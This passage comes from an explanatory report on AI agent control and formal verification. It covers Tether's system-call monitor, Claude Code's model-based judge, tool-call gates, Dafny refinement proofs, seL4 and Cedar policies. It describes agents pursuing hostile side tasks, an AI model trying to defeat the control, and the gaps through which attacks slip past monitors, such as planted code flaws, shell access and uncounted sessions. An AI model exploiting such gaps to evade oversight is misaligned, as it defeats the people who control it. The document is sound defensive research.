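No step in the proofs depends on the agent's intent, so the result covers every sequence of actions the agent could propose. Sistla and colleagues had a language model draft the proofs, which does little harm because the proof checker's kernel rejects any invalid step.

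The proofs start from abstract actions, however, and don't show that Isolate infers the right ones. If Isolate missed the copy in step 2, the report would keep its Public label and the monitor would allow step 3. Sistla and colleagues have no proof for this part and rely on fuzzing, which means running the program on many generated inputs. Their fuzzer generates a random plan of file operations with a known correct result, then turns each operation into one of many concrete commands with the same effect. It runs the resulting script inside Isolate and compares the decision and the final labels with the correct ones.

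Another AI model also tried to defeat the control on ten tasks. Counting only attempts within the control's scope, the model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the system. This is encouraging, but Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies here too. The trusted base therefore includes Isolate's inference, along with the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the proxy and Lean.

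### Tether against a model-based monitor

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode on recorded runs from two collections of realistic computer work. MonitoringBenchHonest contains system administration tasks, and LinuxArena contains software engineering tasks in copies of production environments. The agent did only its main task in the benign runs and also pursued a hostile side task in the adversarial ones. Auto mode used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

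| Runs | Monitor | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
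| | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

When given the policy, the judge raised almost two thirds fewer false alarms but missed eight more attacks. Sistla and colleagues explain that it was inconsistent about network addresses missing from the policy's list of approved ones. A string comparison against that list gives the same result for the same address every time.

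The 100% figure covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can trace and model, so the selection favours Tether. It also excludes runs that could not be replayed from start to finish or whose outside services could not be imitated.

The policy also had an advantage, because a language model revised it in a loop that tested each draft on benchmark traces until the policy satisfied the seven properties without blocking too much legitimate work. Sistla and colleagues say they used no information about the hostile side tasks when they set the labels and lists for each environment. But the results come from the same benchmarks used to refine the rules, so performance on unfamiliar work could well be worse.

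The informed version of auto mode had a lower false-alarm rate than Tether overall, but that result mostly reflects LinuxArena, which supplies 86% of the benign runs. There the informed judge raised a third as many false alarms as Tether, while on MonitoringBenchHonest it raised more than six times as many. If one run in a hundred were an attack, about 18% of the runs Tether blocked would be real attacks, against 21% for the informed judge. Tether's clear advantage is therefore that it misses fewer attacks. Anthropic's own false-alarm figure for auto mode, 0.4%, isn't comparable with these rates because it counts single tool calls by Anthropic employees, not whole runs.

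Tether's 74 false alarms are not all the same kind of mistake. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected system file although the task did not call for it, and in seven it contacted an undeclared outside address. Sistla and colleagues argue that a refusal was right in these cases, and that the control could prompt the user instead.

### What a record of system calls leaves out

The other 17 false alarms show a drawback of working at this level. An agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file on it, including the secret ones. It may never use anything from them, but it makes the same system calls as if it had studied each file, so Tether treats them all as studied and blocks what follows. Sistla and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of system-call monitoring.

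A larger gap is attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as a malicious change to code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. An analysis of which runs a formal monitor could handle found that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required reading the content. The system-call tracer records both a sound bug fix and a planted flaw as a write to a permitted file.

A further 36.3% and 71.5% involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and stop them or ask the user, but it does not yet model what happens inside them. This is lower-quality coverage, because blocking every use of a database also blocks a lot of ordinary software work.

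*AgentSight* (2025), a tool for observing agents, describes a semantic gap between an agent's stated purpose and its system calls. It uses a language model to connect the two by interpreting the combined record. This can help an investigator, but the interpretation again depends on a model's reading of text.

### Checks on tool arguments and database state

For a control to be provable, its rule needs defined terms and facts from a source the agent cannot rewrite. The control doesn't have to work on system calls. An airline's rule "cancel this booking only if the fare allows it" meets these requirements, but only when it is applied to the tool call and the booking database. At the system-call level, the cancellation is just an exchange of bytes with a database server.

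Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested checks of this kind on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The booking tools there accept any well-formed request, even one that airline policy forbids. Of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78% were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. They added four short programs called gates, each of which computes

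g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

before a tool changes anything. The agent receives the reason for a rejection and can try something else.

The share of runs that ended in the correct state rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other tasks could have been due to chance. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test and call the result suggestive.

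One task shows why facts from a database are better evidence than a user's account of them. The user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. A judge that relied on the conversation would base its decision on the false information.

The study also shows that determinism doesn't make a control correct. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejection with the correct solution to the task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were right, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections blocked legitimate calls. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any of the other candidates raised it. A programmer can fix such an error permanently, but someone has to do an audit to find it.

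These results are also more about reliability than security. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks. If a gate crashes, their software lets the call through, which would be a poor choice against an attacker. Gates brought no improvement on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. Rejecting a call also doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task. On one airline task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

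### Using both kinds of monitor

Low-level rules and model-based judgement fail in different cases, which is the main argument for using both. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project, and the agent deletes copies on a shared server when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The policy may allow the agent to delete branches, so only the wording of the request shows that it went too far. Anthropic gives this as a case that its monitor would block. Conversely, Tether can stop a script whose effects nobody could tell from the command line.

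Whether the proofs still hold depends on how the monitors are combined. If an action needs approval from both a policy with proven properties and a judge model, the judge can only make the control stricter, so Tether's seven properties remain true however badly the judge performs. If the judge can instead grant exceptions to the policy's refusals, the combination can permit runs that the proofs don't cover. Sistla and colleagues also suggest having a trusted classifier infer abstract actions where system calls reveal too little, but they note that the guarantee then depends on the classifier being correct.

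Requiring both approvals means more refusals. On the 1,590 benign runs, Tether and the informed version of auto mode would together have raised between 74 and 129 false alarms, depending on how many they had in common. Adding auto mode would not have caught any more of the 344 attacks, because Tether already blocked them all. Any benefit would have to come from the runs that Sistla and colleagues excluded, and their comparison did not measure auto mode on those.

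Existing products already mix the approaches to some extent. Claude Code applies fixed rules before it consults the judge, and these allow file reads and edits inside the project. Auto mode suspends any user rule that would allow arbitrary code to run, since such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the addition of "hard denies", which are categories of action, such as sending secrets outside, that the judge is designed never to approve. The judge still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories, so a hard deny is not a fixed rule, despite its name. In outside testing by Apollo Research, the judge missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

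The KAIROS policy releases an effect if the values that control it come from a trusted source, such as the user's task. If the policy cannot settle a case, the monitor holds the effect while the agent continues provisionally, which leaves time for a slower decision.

A person could make that decision, but people approve too readily. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no real project to lose, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But a low-level control that sends every database query to a person for approval would probably cause the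 same fatigue. Still, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

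## What does a proof of the enforcement layer establish?

The enforcement layer is the monitor and the code that carries out its decisions. A proof about this layer can support the first of the five claims about a control, that its decisions match the written policy. Sistla and colleagues' Lean proofs support this claim for a policy, over action sequences of any length. Moon and Varshney proved it for an agent framework, the program that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls, and believe theirs is the first such proof for a framework.

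### Replacing the AI with an arbitrary choice

Moon and Varshney worked in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks whether code meets the conditions its programmer has stated. They represent the AI as a method without a body. The method's declaration states that it returns a value of type `Action` but not how it picks one, so Dafny accepts the program only if the conditions hold for every value of that type. Specialists call such a method a havoc oracle. At the law firm, the type might contain "read file p" and "email text b to the addresses r", for every possible p, b and r.

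Formally, an oracle is any function from the history of a run to the next action. This includes an AI that behaves well for a thousand steps and then misbehaves, one that adjusts its tactics after each refusal, and one that follows instructions planted in a document. The proof also covers random oracles, because it holds for every sequence of actions they could produce.

On this basis, Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the strongest guarantee each can give. Red teaming gives an empirical guarantee, which covers the inputs testers tried. Alignment training can at best give a distributional guarantee, which covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A universal guarantee covers every value of the action type, and they argue that no method acting on the AI itself can provide one, because every such method depends on learned behaviour.

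### The soundness theorem

The theorem describes a program as a machine that moves between states. In state s it receives an action a, produces an event e and moves to a new state s′. A boundary event represents an effect that the framework lets out, such as a file read or a tool call. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The policy is a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′), a yes-or-no test on a single step. For the firm's email rule, Π is false exactly when e is the delivery of an email with any address other than the lawyer's.

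The proof compares two machines. The specification machine is as simple as possible: on a request to send, it delivers the email if every address is permitted, and otherwise does nothing. The program machine describes the actual framework, with its counters, lists and history. The program machine *refines* the specification machine if one can define which states and which events of the two correspond, such that:

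- (R1) their initial states correspond;
- (R2) whenever the two are in corresponding states and the program machine takes a step on action a, the specification machine can take a step on the same a that produces a corresponding event and ends in a corresponding state;
- (R3) if the specification machine's step obeys its policy, the program machine's matching step obeys the program's policy.

The theorem has two premises. One is that the specification machine obeys its policy on every step, for every sequence of actions. The other is that the program machine refines it. The conclusion is that every step of the program machine obeys the program's policy, whatever oracle supplies the actions. The induction behind it follows the two machines side by side:

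```
specification:  σ0 --a0--> σ1 --a1--> σ2 --a2--> ...
                 |          |          |
program:        s0 --a0--> s1 --a1--> s2 --a2--> ...
```

1. Take any oracle and any run of the program machine that it could produce.
2. By R1, the two initial states correspond.
3. Suppose the states still correspond after i steps. The program machine takes its next step on action aᵢ. By R2, the specification machine can take a step on the same action, and the new states correspond again. So the specification machine can follow the whole run.
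4. It has followed the run using the oracle's own actions. The first premise covers every sequence of actions, including this one, so each of its steps obeys the specification's policy.
5. By R3, each step of the program machine obeys the program's policy.

This would catch a bug in the firm's email monitor, which checked only the first address and so delivered an email to the lawyer with a stranger copied in. The specification machine never produces such an event. The proof's writer could try to match the delivery with a harmless event, but then R3 would fail, because the specification's step would obey the policy and the program's would not. Either way, Dafny would report an obligation that it cannot prove.

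The theorem covers only safety, and it applies only to the mathematical model. To extend it to the deployed system, Moon and Varshney add the condition that every real effect is represented by some event in the program machine, which is the same as requiring complete mediation.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) similarly proves soundness for a layer that checks typed effects, regardless of how the agent arrived at them. It develops a formal model but no implementation, whereas Moon and Varshney have a program that runs.

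### The PocketFlow proof

That program is based on PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph. Each node does some work and returns a label, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified this dispatch loop with an interface of four kinds of action and a policy of three rules:

- The agent may read a file only if its path lies under the workspace root, the folder set aside for the task.
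- It may call a tool only if the tool is on an allowlist.
- It may take a further step only while the step count is within a fixed limit.

Language models wrote the specification, the program machine and the proofs, in a pipeline that is itself a PocketFlow workflow. Moon and Varshney tried the pipeline in four runs on two workflows: a file-reading agent and an agent that looks up documents before it answers. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny then checked each path through the workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and accepted every final proof.

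These times are impressive, but they come from a very small case. A careful programmer could probably read a 100-line loop and confirm that it checks an allowlist before it calls a tool. The method would be more valuable on a framework too large to check by reading, and Moon and Varshney name interfaces with dozens of kinds of action, such as LangChain's, as the real test.

### What still has to be right

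After the proof, Moon and Varshney list the following as the trusted base:

- the program's policy, since the proof takes it as given;
- the definitions of which states and events correspond;
- the assumption that the agent has no route to an outside effect except through the verified loop;
- the parser that turns the AI's raw output into a value of type `Action`, and the small piece of code that hands this value to the loop;
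- Dafny's verifier, and the compiler that translates the verified program into Python.

The PocketFlow theorem states the file rule as `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. If this compares characters, as the name suggests, then with the root `/cases/12` the rule also accepts `/cases/123/notes.txt`, which belongs to another client. A slash at the end of the root would fix this particular example, but the proof would hold with or without it, because it shows only that the program follows the rule as written.

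Moon and Varshney expect a deployed system to fail in three ways. A proof can fail, an effect can bypass the interface, or the policy can miss something its authors wanted. Dafny can detect only the failed proof.

The theorem applies only to the program machine, which does not represent concurrency, timing or hardware faults. The program that actually runs is Python on an ordinary interpreter and operating system. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python on mixed streams of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. These tests are useful evidence that the compiler worked correctly, but they do not prove it.

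The choice of actions matters even more. Suppose the firm adds a general shell action, which runs any command the agent writes, and puts it on the allowlist. The theorem still guarantees that the framework runs a shell only when the policy allows it, but it doesn't cover what the command then reads or sends. This is a serious restriction because coding agents do much of their work in a shell. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a shell or a similar primitive collapses the guarantee, and they advise exposing as few actions as possible, each as narrow as possible.

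They also argue that the guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable, because it depends on ordinary code. This is true of the theorem, since an AI that is better at finding flaws still cannot make the verified loop emit a forbidden event. But such an AI is more likely to find the forgotten calendar tool or the bug in the Python interpreter, so a deployment whose assumptions are slightly false could become less safe as agents improve.

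### Rules that held because a list was empty

Dafny and Lean both reject a wrong proof from a language model, but no such check catches a wrong specification. A model given the code may write a specification that only describes what the code already does, which the code automatically satisfies. Moon and Varshney therefore use what they call an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property receives the interface and a template of standard properties, but not the code.

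They also required every specification to pass three gates before the final proof attempt:

1. Dafny can parse and type-check the specification within thirty seconds.
2. If one strips the proof of its substance, leaving only trivial conditions, verification fails. A specification that still passed would demand nothing.
3. If a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, verification fails again.

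Running the pipeline without the barrier made little difference on the file-reading agent. The specifications written with access to the code contained a few traces of it, such as comments citing line numbers, but none merely redescribed the code.

The document agent gave a more worrying result. Its sensitive operation adds a document to a list called `docs_read` if the document is on a list of allowed documents. The template had neither list, and its closest fields were a list of tool calls and a list of allowed tools. With the barrier up, the language model used those fields instead and recorded each document as a tool call. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the allowlist" then meant that every recorded document was on the list of allowed documents, which is a real restriction even though the rule refers to tool calls.

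Without the barrier, the language model detected that the fields did not match and left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step. The list started empty, so the rule was vacuously true, meaning that it held for every entry because there were no entries. The agent could have added any document without breaking the rule.

This specification passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted its proof. The gates did not detect the problem because they test the proof as a whole. The proof contained other obligations, for example that the length of the history agrees with the step count. When the second gate removed the substance of the proof, those obligations failed, so the specification passed that gate. The gate did not test whether each safety rule applied to anything.

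Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule's list is non-empty in some reachable state, but they had not yet added this check to the pipeline. One of the four runs showed that Dafny can verify a specification in which an empty rule leaves the sensitive operation unguarded. Four runs are too few to estimate how often such rules occur.

### The seL4 kernel

Proofs about enforcement code are older than AI agents, and the best-known one is about an operating system's kernel, the part that runs with full access to the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory. The kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, so it does little else, and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification describes, which they call functional correctness.

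This is stronger than the PocketFlow result because the specification states what the kernel must do as well as what it must not do. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it finishes, as long as the assumptions hold.

Klein and colleagues used the same method seventeen years earlier. They applied refinement twice, first from an abstract specification to a detailed design and then from the design to the C code. They also represented the programs that run on the kernel as steps that may change any memory those programs can access. The proof therefore covers every program, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious", much as a havoc oracle covers every AI.

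The effort was far greater. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (individual processor instructions). Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified because the proof left out the 1,200 lines that start the machine. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or roughly 27 lines for each verified line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take only six.

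They also recorded 16 defects found before verification of the C code began in earnest, while students were using the kernel and other developers were moving it to a second type of processor. Verification then found 144 more. None of the 144 involved a flawed algorithm, because the earlier stage of the proof had already dealt with those. That stage led to some 500 changes in the specification and design, about half of them to fix bugs, including missing checks on user input.

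Klein and colleagues anticipated the objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accepted this but replied that the specification is about a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation, and that its concepts are easier to reason about.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside the proof today:

- about 340 lines of assembly code, in the version for Arm processors;
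- the 1,200 lines of start-up code;
- the hardware itself, including the correct handling of its caches and of the tables that map memory addresses;
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, which must be absent or well behaved.

The last assumption is a practical burden, since it means that somebody has to verify the drivers for such devices too.

In 2009 the list also included the compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks that the machine code matches the C. Later proofs show that the kernel stops a program from changing another's data without permission (integrity), from blocking its access to resources (availability) and from learning its secrets (confidentiality). Confidentiality needed its own proof because refinement allows a program to have fewer possible runs than its specification, and removing runs can create a leak, as happened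 with the agent that chose a meeting day at random. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the confidentiality proof now also covers 64-bit Arm processors.

The seL4 project's own record is good evidence that proofs of this type work. The project reports no functional correctness defects in its verified code since 2009. In that time, developers found defects in every unverified part, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The proof's list of assumptions was therefore a good guide to where the remaining defects were.

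Only particular versions of seL4 are verified. In seL4's 2024 status overview, 18 of 32 configurations counted as verified, and the finished proofs were for a kernel running on a single processor core. Some of the defects in unverified code are in the multicore version, which a busy server would probably need. The confidentiality proof also does not cover timing leaks, in which a program can learn a secret from how long an operation takes. Sison (2026) describes a continuing effort, dependent on new hardware guarantees, to prove that seL4 prevents these leaks. He also reports that what the reference manual leads developers to expect is "not quite yet what's been proved".

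### Does sandboxing give only empirical assurance?

In Moon and Varshney's ranking, sandboxing offers at most an empirical guarantee, while containment verification offers a universal one. A sandbox confines the whole agent process using the operating system's kernel or a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. As evidence of sandboxing's limits, they cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. The flaw supports their claim for tools such as Docker and Bubblewrap, which rely on the Linux kernel.

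However, it is wrong as a claim about the most that sandboxing can achieve. The seL4 proofs cover every program that might run on the kernel, which is a universal guarantee in Moon and Varshney's sense. Moon and Varshney cite seL4, but only to point out that its proof, like theirs, excludes hardware faults.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now has a verified component of this kind in its commercial cloud as well. The Nitro Isolation Engine, written in Rust, is the part of the AWS hypervisor that separates customers' virtual machines. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, credits seL4 as an inspiration and puts the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in a 2026 presentation, put them at 330,000. They proved that the component behaves as specified, that one virtual machine's operations leave another's private state unchanged, and that a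 virtual machine's state stays hidden except for information the design allows out. InfoQ (2026) covered the engine's general release in June.

AWS says the verification is partial. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, limits it to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among its assumptions. Chong and colleagues list the management of attached devices as future work. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, but for now outsiders have to rely on AWS's own account.

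Still, verifying a hypervisor establishes different properties from verifying a framework. It can show that the law firm's agent cannot read the memory of another customer's machine. But those properties don't include which recipients are permitted, so an email to a stranger sent through the machine's own network connection violates none of them. Moon and Varshney's type of proof can include the rule about recipients but doesn't cover anything below the framework.

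Using both a verified loop and a verified isolation component, as Moon and Varshney recommend, would leave the layers between them unproven: the Python interpreter, its libraries and the operating system inside the virtual machine. An agent that exploited a bug in one of these layers could bypass the recipient rule. If the assumptions behind the hypervisor's proof held, the agent would still be confined to its virtual machine, with whatever network access that machine has.

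### Bounded checks and proofs over all runs

Some studies that report formal verification of agent controls use a weaker method, bounded model checking. A model checker starts from the initial state of a small model and explores every state that the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it can print the steps that led to it. Nobody has to write a proof, so this method takes much less work.

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, applied this method to a proposed control that prevents an AI from generating any action its policy forbids. The example is an agent that recommends drug doses for children with cancer. Sharma described the design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used the model checker TLC to check that the design denies any action that is invalid under the current policy. TLC generated 1,738 states, of which 324 were distinct and none was more than eight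 steps from the start, and found no violation.

The check is limited more by the size of the model than by the length of a run. If TLC visited every state the model can reach, longer runs only return to states already checked. But the model has one agent, three actions and at most five policy versions, so none of its 324 states can show a fault that needs two agents to act at once or a sixth version. Sharma acknowledges these limits and the lack of realistic conflicts between policy updates, and defends the small model with the common observation that most design errors show up in small cases. Sharma leaves an unbounded proof to future work.

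The actions in the model are also just names (`safe_dosage`, `unsafe_dosage` and `escalate_case`), so the check cannot show that the control would recognise an actual dose as too high. Sharma explicitly assumes that the policy's rules are correct.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses both TLC and an unbounded proof on the same specification, which makes the difference between them easy to see. Khan built a gate that holds an agent's effects until a person approves them. The gate must never release an effect that is awaiting approval or has been rejected, release the same effect twice, or release anything from a run after it is cancelled. TLC tried every order in which requests, decisions and cancellations could arrive. The number of states rises steeply with the number of runs and the number of distinct effects, which the gate identifies by keys.

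| Study | Limits of the model | Distinct states |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 1 agent, 3 actions, 5 policy versions | 324 |
| Khan | 2 runs, 2 keys | 729 |
| Khan | 3 runs, 3 keys | 804,357 |
| Khan | 4 runs, 3 keys | 74,805,201 |

The largest search reached a depth of 17 and took about 29 minutes on 16 processor threads. It found no violation, but it does not cover a fifth run. Khan then proved the same properties for any number of runs and keys with TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+.

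Such a proof works by induction, so it must show that no single step from a state satisfying the property can break it. A property can be true and still fail this test. For example, the firm's two-state monitor refuses to send anything once the agent has read a confidential note. If the agent had read a note while the monitor was still in CLEAN, the next step could send an email and break the rule. This state can never occur, but the rule alone does not exclude it, so the induction fails. The prover has to add a second statement, that the monitor is in READ whenever the agent has read a note, and prove both together.

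A model checker doesn't need these extra statements, called invariants, because it only visits states that can occur. A person writing a proof often spends most of their effort finding them. Klein and colleagues needed over 150 invariants, which took up 80% of the effort in the first stage of the seL4 proof. Khan's specification is far smaller and needed three.

Search and proof work well together because a quick search can expose a design error before anyone spends months trying to prove the design correct. Mulligan reports that AWS engineers use both proofs and a bounded model checker for Rust on the Nitro component.

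Neither method by itself connects a specification to the code that runs. Khan's gate is a Rust program, but the unbounded proof covers a TLA+ model of it. Khan ran over 12 million operations through both the model and the program and found no difference in behaviour. Khan also checked the concurrent Rust code directly, but only for a limited set of orderings. Khan describes the link between model and program as evidence of refinement, not proof. Moon and Varshney rely on a compiler for this link, as does AWS. seL4's proof reaches the machine code on the processors that its binary checking supports.

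## Does the policy say what its authors meant?

A correct monitor enforces a wrong policy, such as the law firm's rule with the mistaken email domain, as faithfully as a right one.

Getting the policy right involves three jobs: translating the firm's prose into rules that a monitor can evaluate, checking those rules against invariants, and deciding whether those invariants are the ones the firm wants. Invariants here are general statements that every decision must satisfy, such as "no case text reaches anyone except the outside lawyer".

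Checking rules against invariants is the only job that software can take over completely, because both are formal statements. Software can also draft rules and point out oddities, but it can't prove that the rules correctly translate a prose policy or that the invariants capture what people want, because neither the prose nor what people want is stated formally.

### How Cedar decides a request

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. A request in Cedar consists of a principal (whoever is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which holds details such as a tool's arguments. Each rule either permits or forbids the requests it matches. As AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains, the default is refusal, and a matching forbid rule overrides every permit. For a request q:

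allow(q) ⇔ some permit rule matches q, and no forbid rule matches q

The order of the rules in Cedar makes no difference. Cedar also has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, so every evaluation finishes and identical requests get identical decisions.

AWS's Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore uses Cedar to control agents. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against the rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from an identity token that the language model cannot alter, but the model fills in the quantity. The rule can therefore check that the quantity is at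 least 50, but not that the customer ordered that many.

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean, the proof language that Tether also uses, and proved properties of the model. The production code is a separate program in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how they check that the two agree by differential random testing, which runs both on the same generated inputs and compares the outputs. For parts of the Rust code with no Lean counterpart, they test stated properties directly. They found and fixed four bugs while building the model and proving that Cedar's policy validator is sound.

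Running the Lean model, as Tether does, would avoid the comparison. But few developers know Lean, the language lacks useful libraries, and *How We Built Cedar* also warns that a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole. The link between the proofs and the production code therefore rests on strong test evidence, much like Khan's for the approval gate.

### Two email rules and a counterexample

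*Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the Cedar language, says the language's design allows a sound and complete logical encoding. A tool turns the rules into a formula whose variables stand for the parts of a request, then passes it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Because the encoding is sound and complete, the solver's answer is also correct for the rules themselves, for every possible request.

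AWS runs several checks of this kind when a customer writes rules or attaches them to a gateway:

- A permit rule that requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum can never match, probably because the author wrote "and" for "or".
- A permit rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items matches every order.
- A permit rule for gold customers' refunds under $100 has no effect if another rule forbids their refunds under $500.

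The same method can compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an exception blocks discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor narrows it to orders of more than 200 items. This loosens the policy, even though adding a condition looks like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

None of these checks depends on what the organisation wants. The law firm's agent may now also arrange meetings with witnesses and experts, and each email has one recipient. The checks would find no fault with the following two rules for the agent.

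```
// Rule A: the agent may write to anyone in the case contacts
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.recipientInContacts };

// Rule B: only the outside lawyer may receive case files
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.attachmentHasCaseText }
unless { context.recipient == "lawyer@example.com" };
```

Assume that the firm's own software, not the agent, works out whether an attachment or a message body contains case text, using labels that follow the data. Each rule is reasonable. The partner reads the pair as "contacts may hear from the agent, but only the lawyer gets case material", which as an invariant is:

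for every request q, if allow(q) and recipient(q) ≠ lawyer, then neither the attachment nor the body of q contains case text

The solver searches for a request that breaks it. Let r be the recipient, L the lawyer's address, k "r is in the contacts", a "the attachment contains case text" and b "the body contains case text". The formula is

k ∧ ¬(a ∧ r ≠ L) ∧ r ≠ L ∧ (a ∨ b)

The first two parts state that the rules allow the email, and the last two that it breaks the invariant. Since r ≠ L, the second part forces a to be false, so b has to be true. The solver returns a request such as this one:

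| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| r (recipient) | witness@example.org |
| k (in the contacts) | true |
| a (case text in attachment) | false |
| b (case text in body) | true |

The agent can paste the case file into a message to a witness. Rule A alone also allows violations of the invariant. Rule B seems to fix this, but it covers only attachments. If the firm changes Rule B's condition to "the attachment or the body contains case text", the second part of the formula becomes ¬((a ∨ b) ∧ r ≠ L). That contradicts the last two parts, so no counterexample exists.

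The solver takes the values of a and b as given, so the result doesn't cover labelling errors. The invariant also doesn't mention an email's subject line, so the corrected rules pass the check even though the agent can still put a client's secret there. The solver can't detect this omission, though a person who reads the counterexample might well think of the subject line.

### Rules about earlier events

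Cedar considers one request at a time, so it cannot by itself express "send nothing outside after reading the confidential notes". Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, adds conditions on what the agent did earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not support those conditions, which AWS gave as its reason for creating a separate language. This is a serious loss because it is hard to tell by reading whether a rule about sequences is correct. Some rules with memory can still be verified, as Sistla and colleagues showed by proving invariants of Tether's policy over sequences of any length.

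InfoQ repeats an AWS example of a one-word error that lets an agent exceed its transfer limit. A rule caps the agent's total transfers at $5,000, and the agent issues three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up responses, meaning completed transfers, it allows all three because none has completed yet. If it adds up requests, it refuses the third.

AWS also offers a way to generate Dogwood rules from a prose document. A language model splits the document into single requirements, sets aside those Dogwood cannot express, and translates the rest. A compiler then checks that each rule is well formed and refers to real tools and arguments. If a rule fails, the model tries again. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that this check "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". For example, AWS would set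 aside a requirement to act in the customer's best financial interest, because no condition on a tool call corresponds to it. If the model translated it anyway, the resulting rule might pass the compiler but enforce something else.

One of AWS's examples shows how a translation can look right and still be narrower than the prose. The requirement limits the agent to three attempted refunds against the same account within one hour. The generated rule counts refund requests for that account over the past hour, and AWS comments that the wording leaves nothing to infer. But Dogwood's history covers only the current session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count. The rule therefore allows three refund requests per account per hour in each session, which a bank's compliance officer probably did not intend. The generated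 text doesn't show this difference, so a reviewer would have to know how AWS stores the history to notice it.

A trial run can expose some misunderstandings. AWS lets a customer run a temporal policy in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. Staff can then look for surprising decisions, but only among requests made during the trial.

### A Datalog policy and what its authors left out

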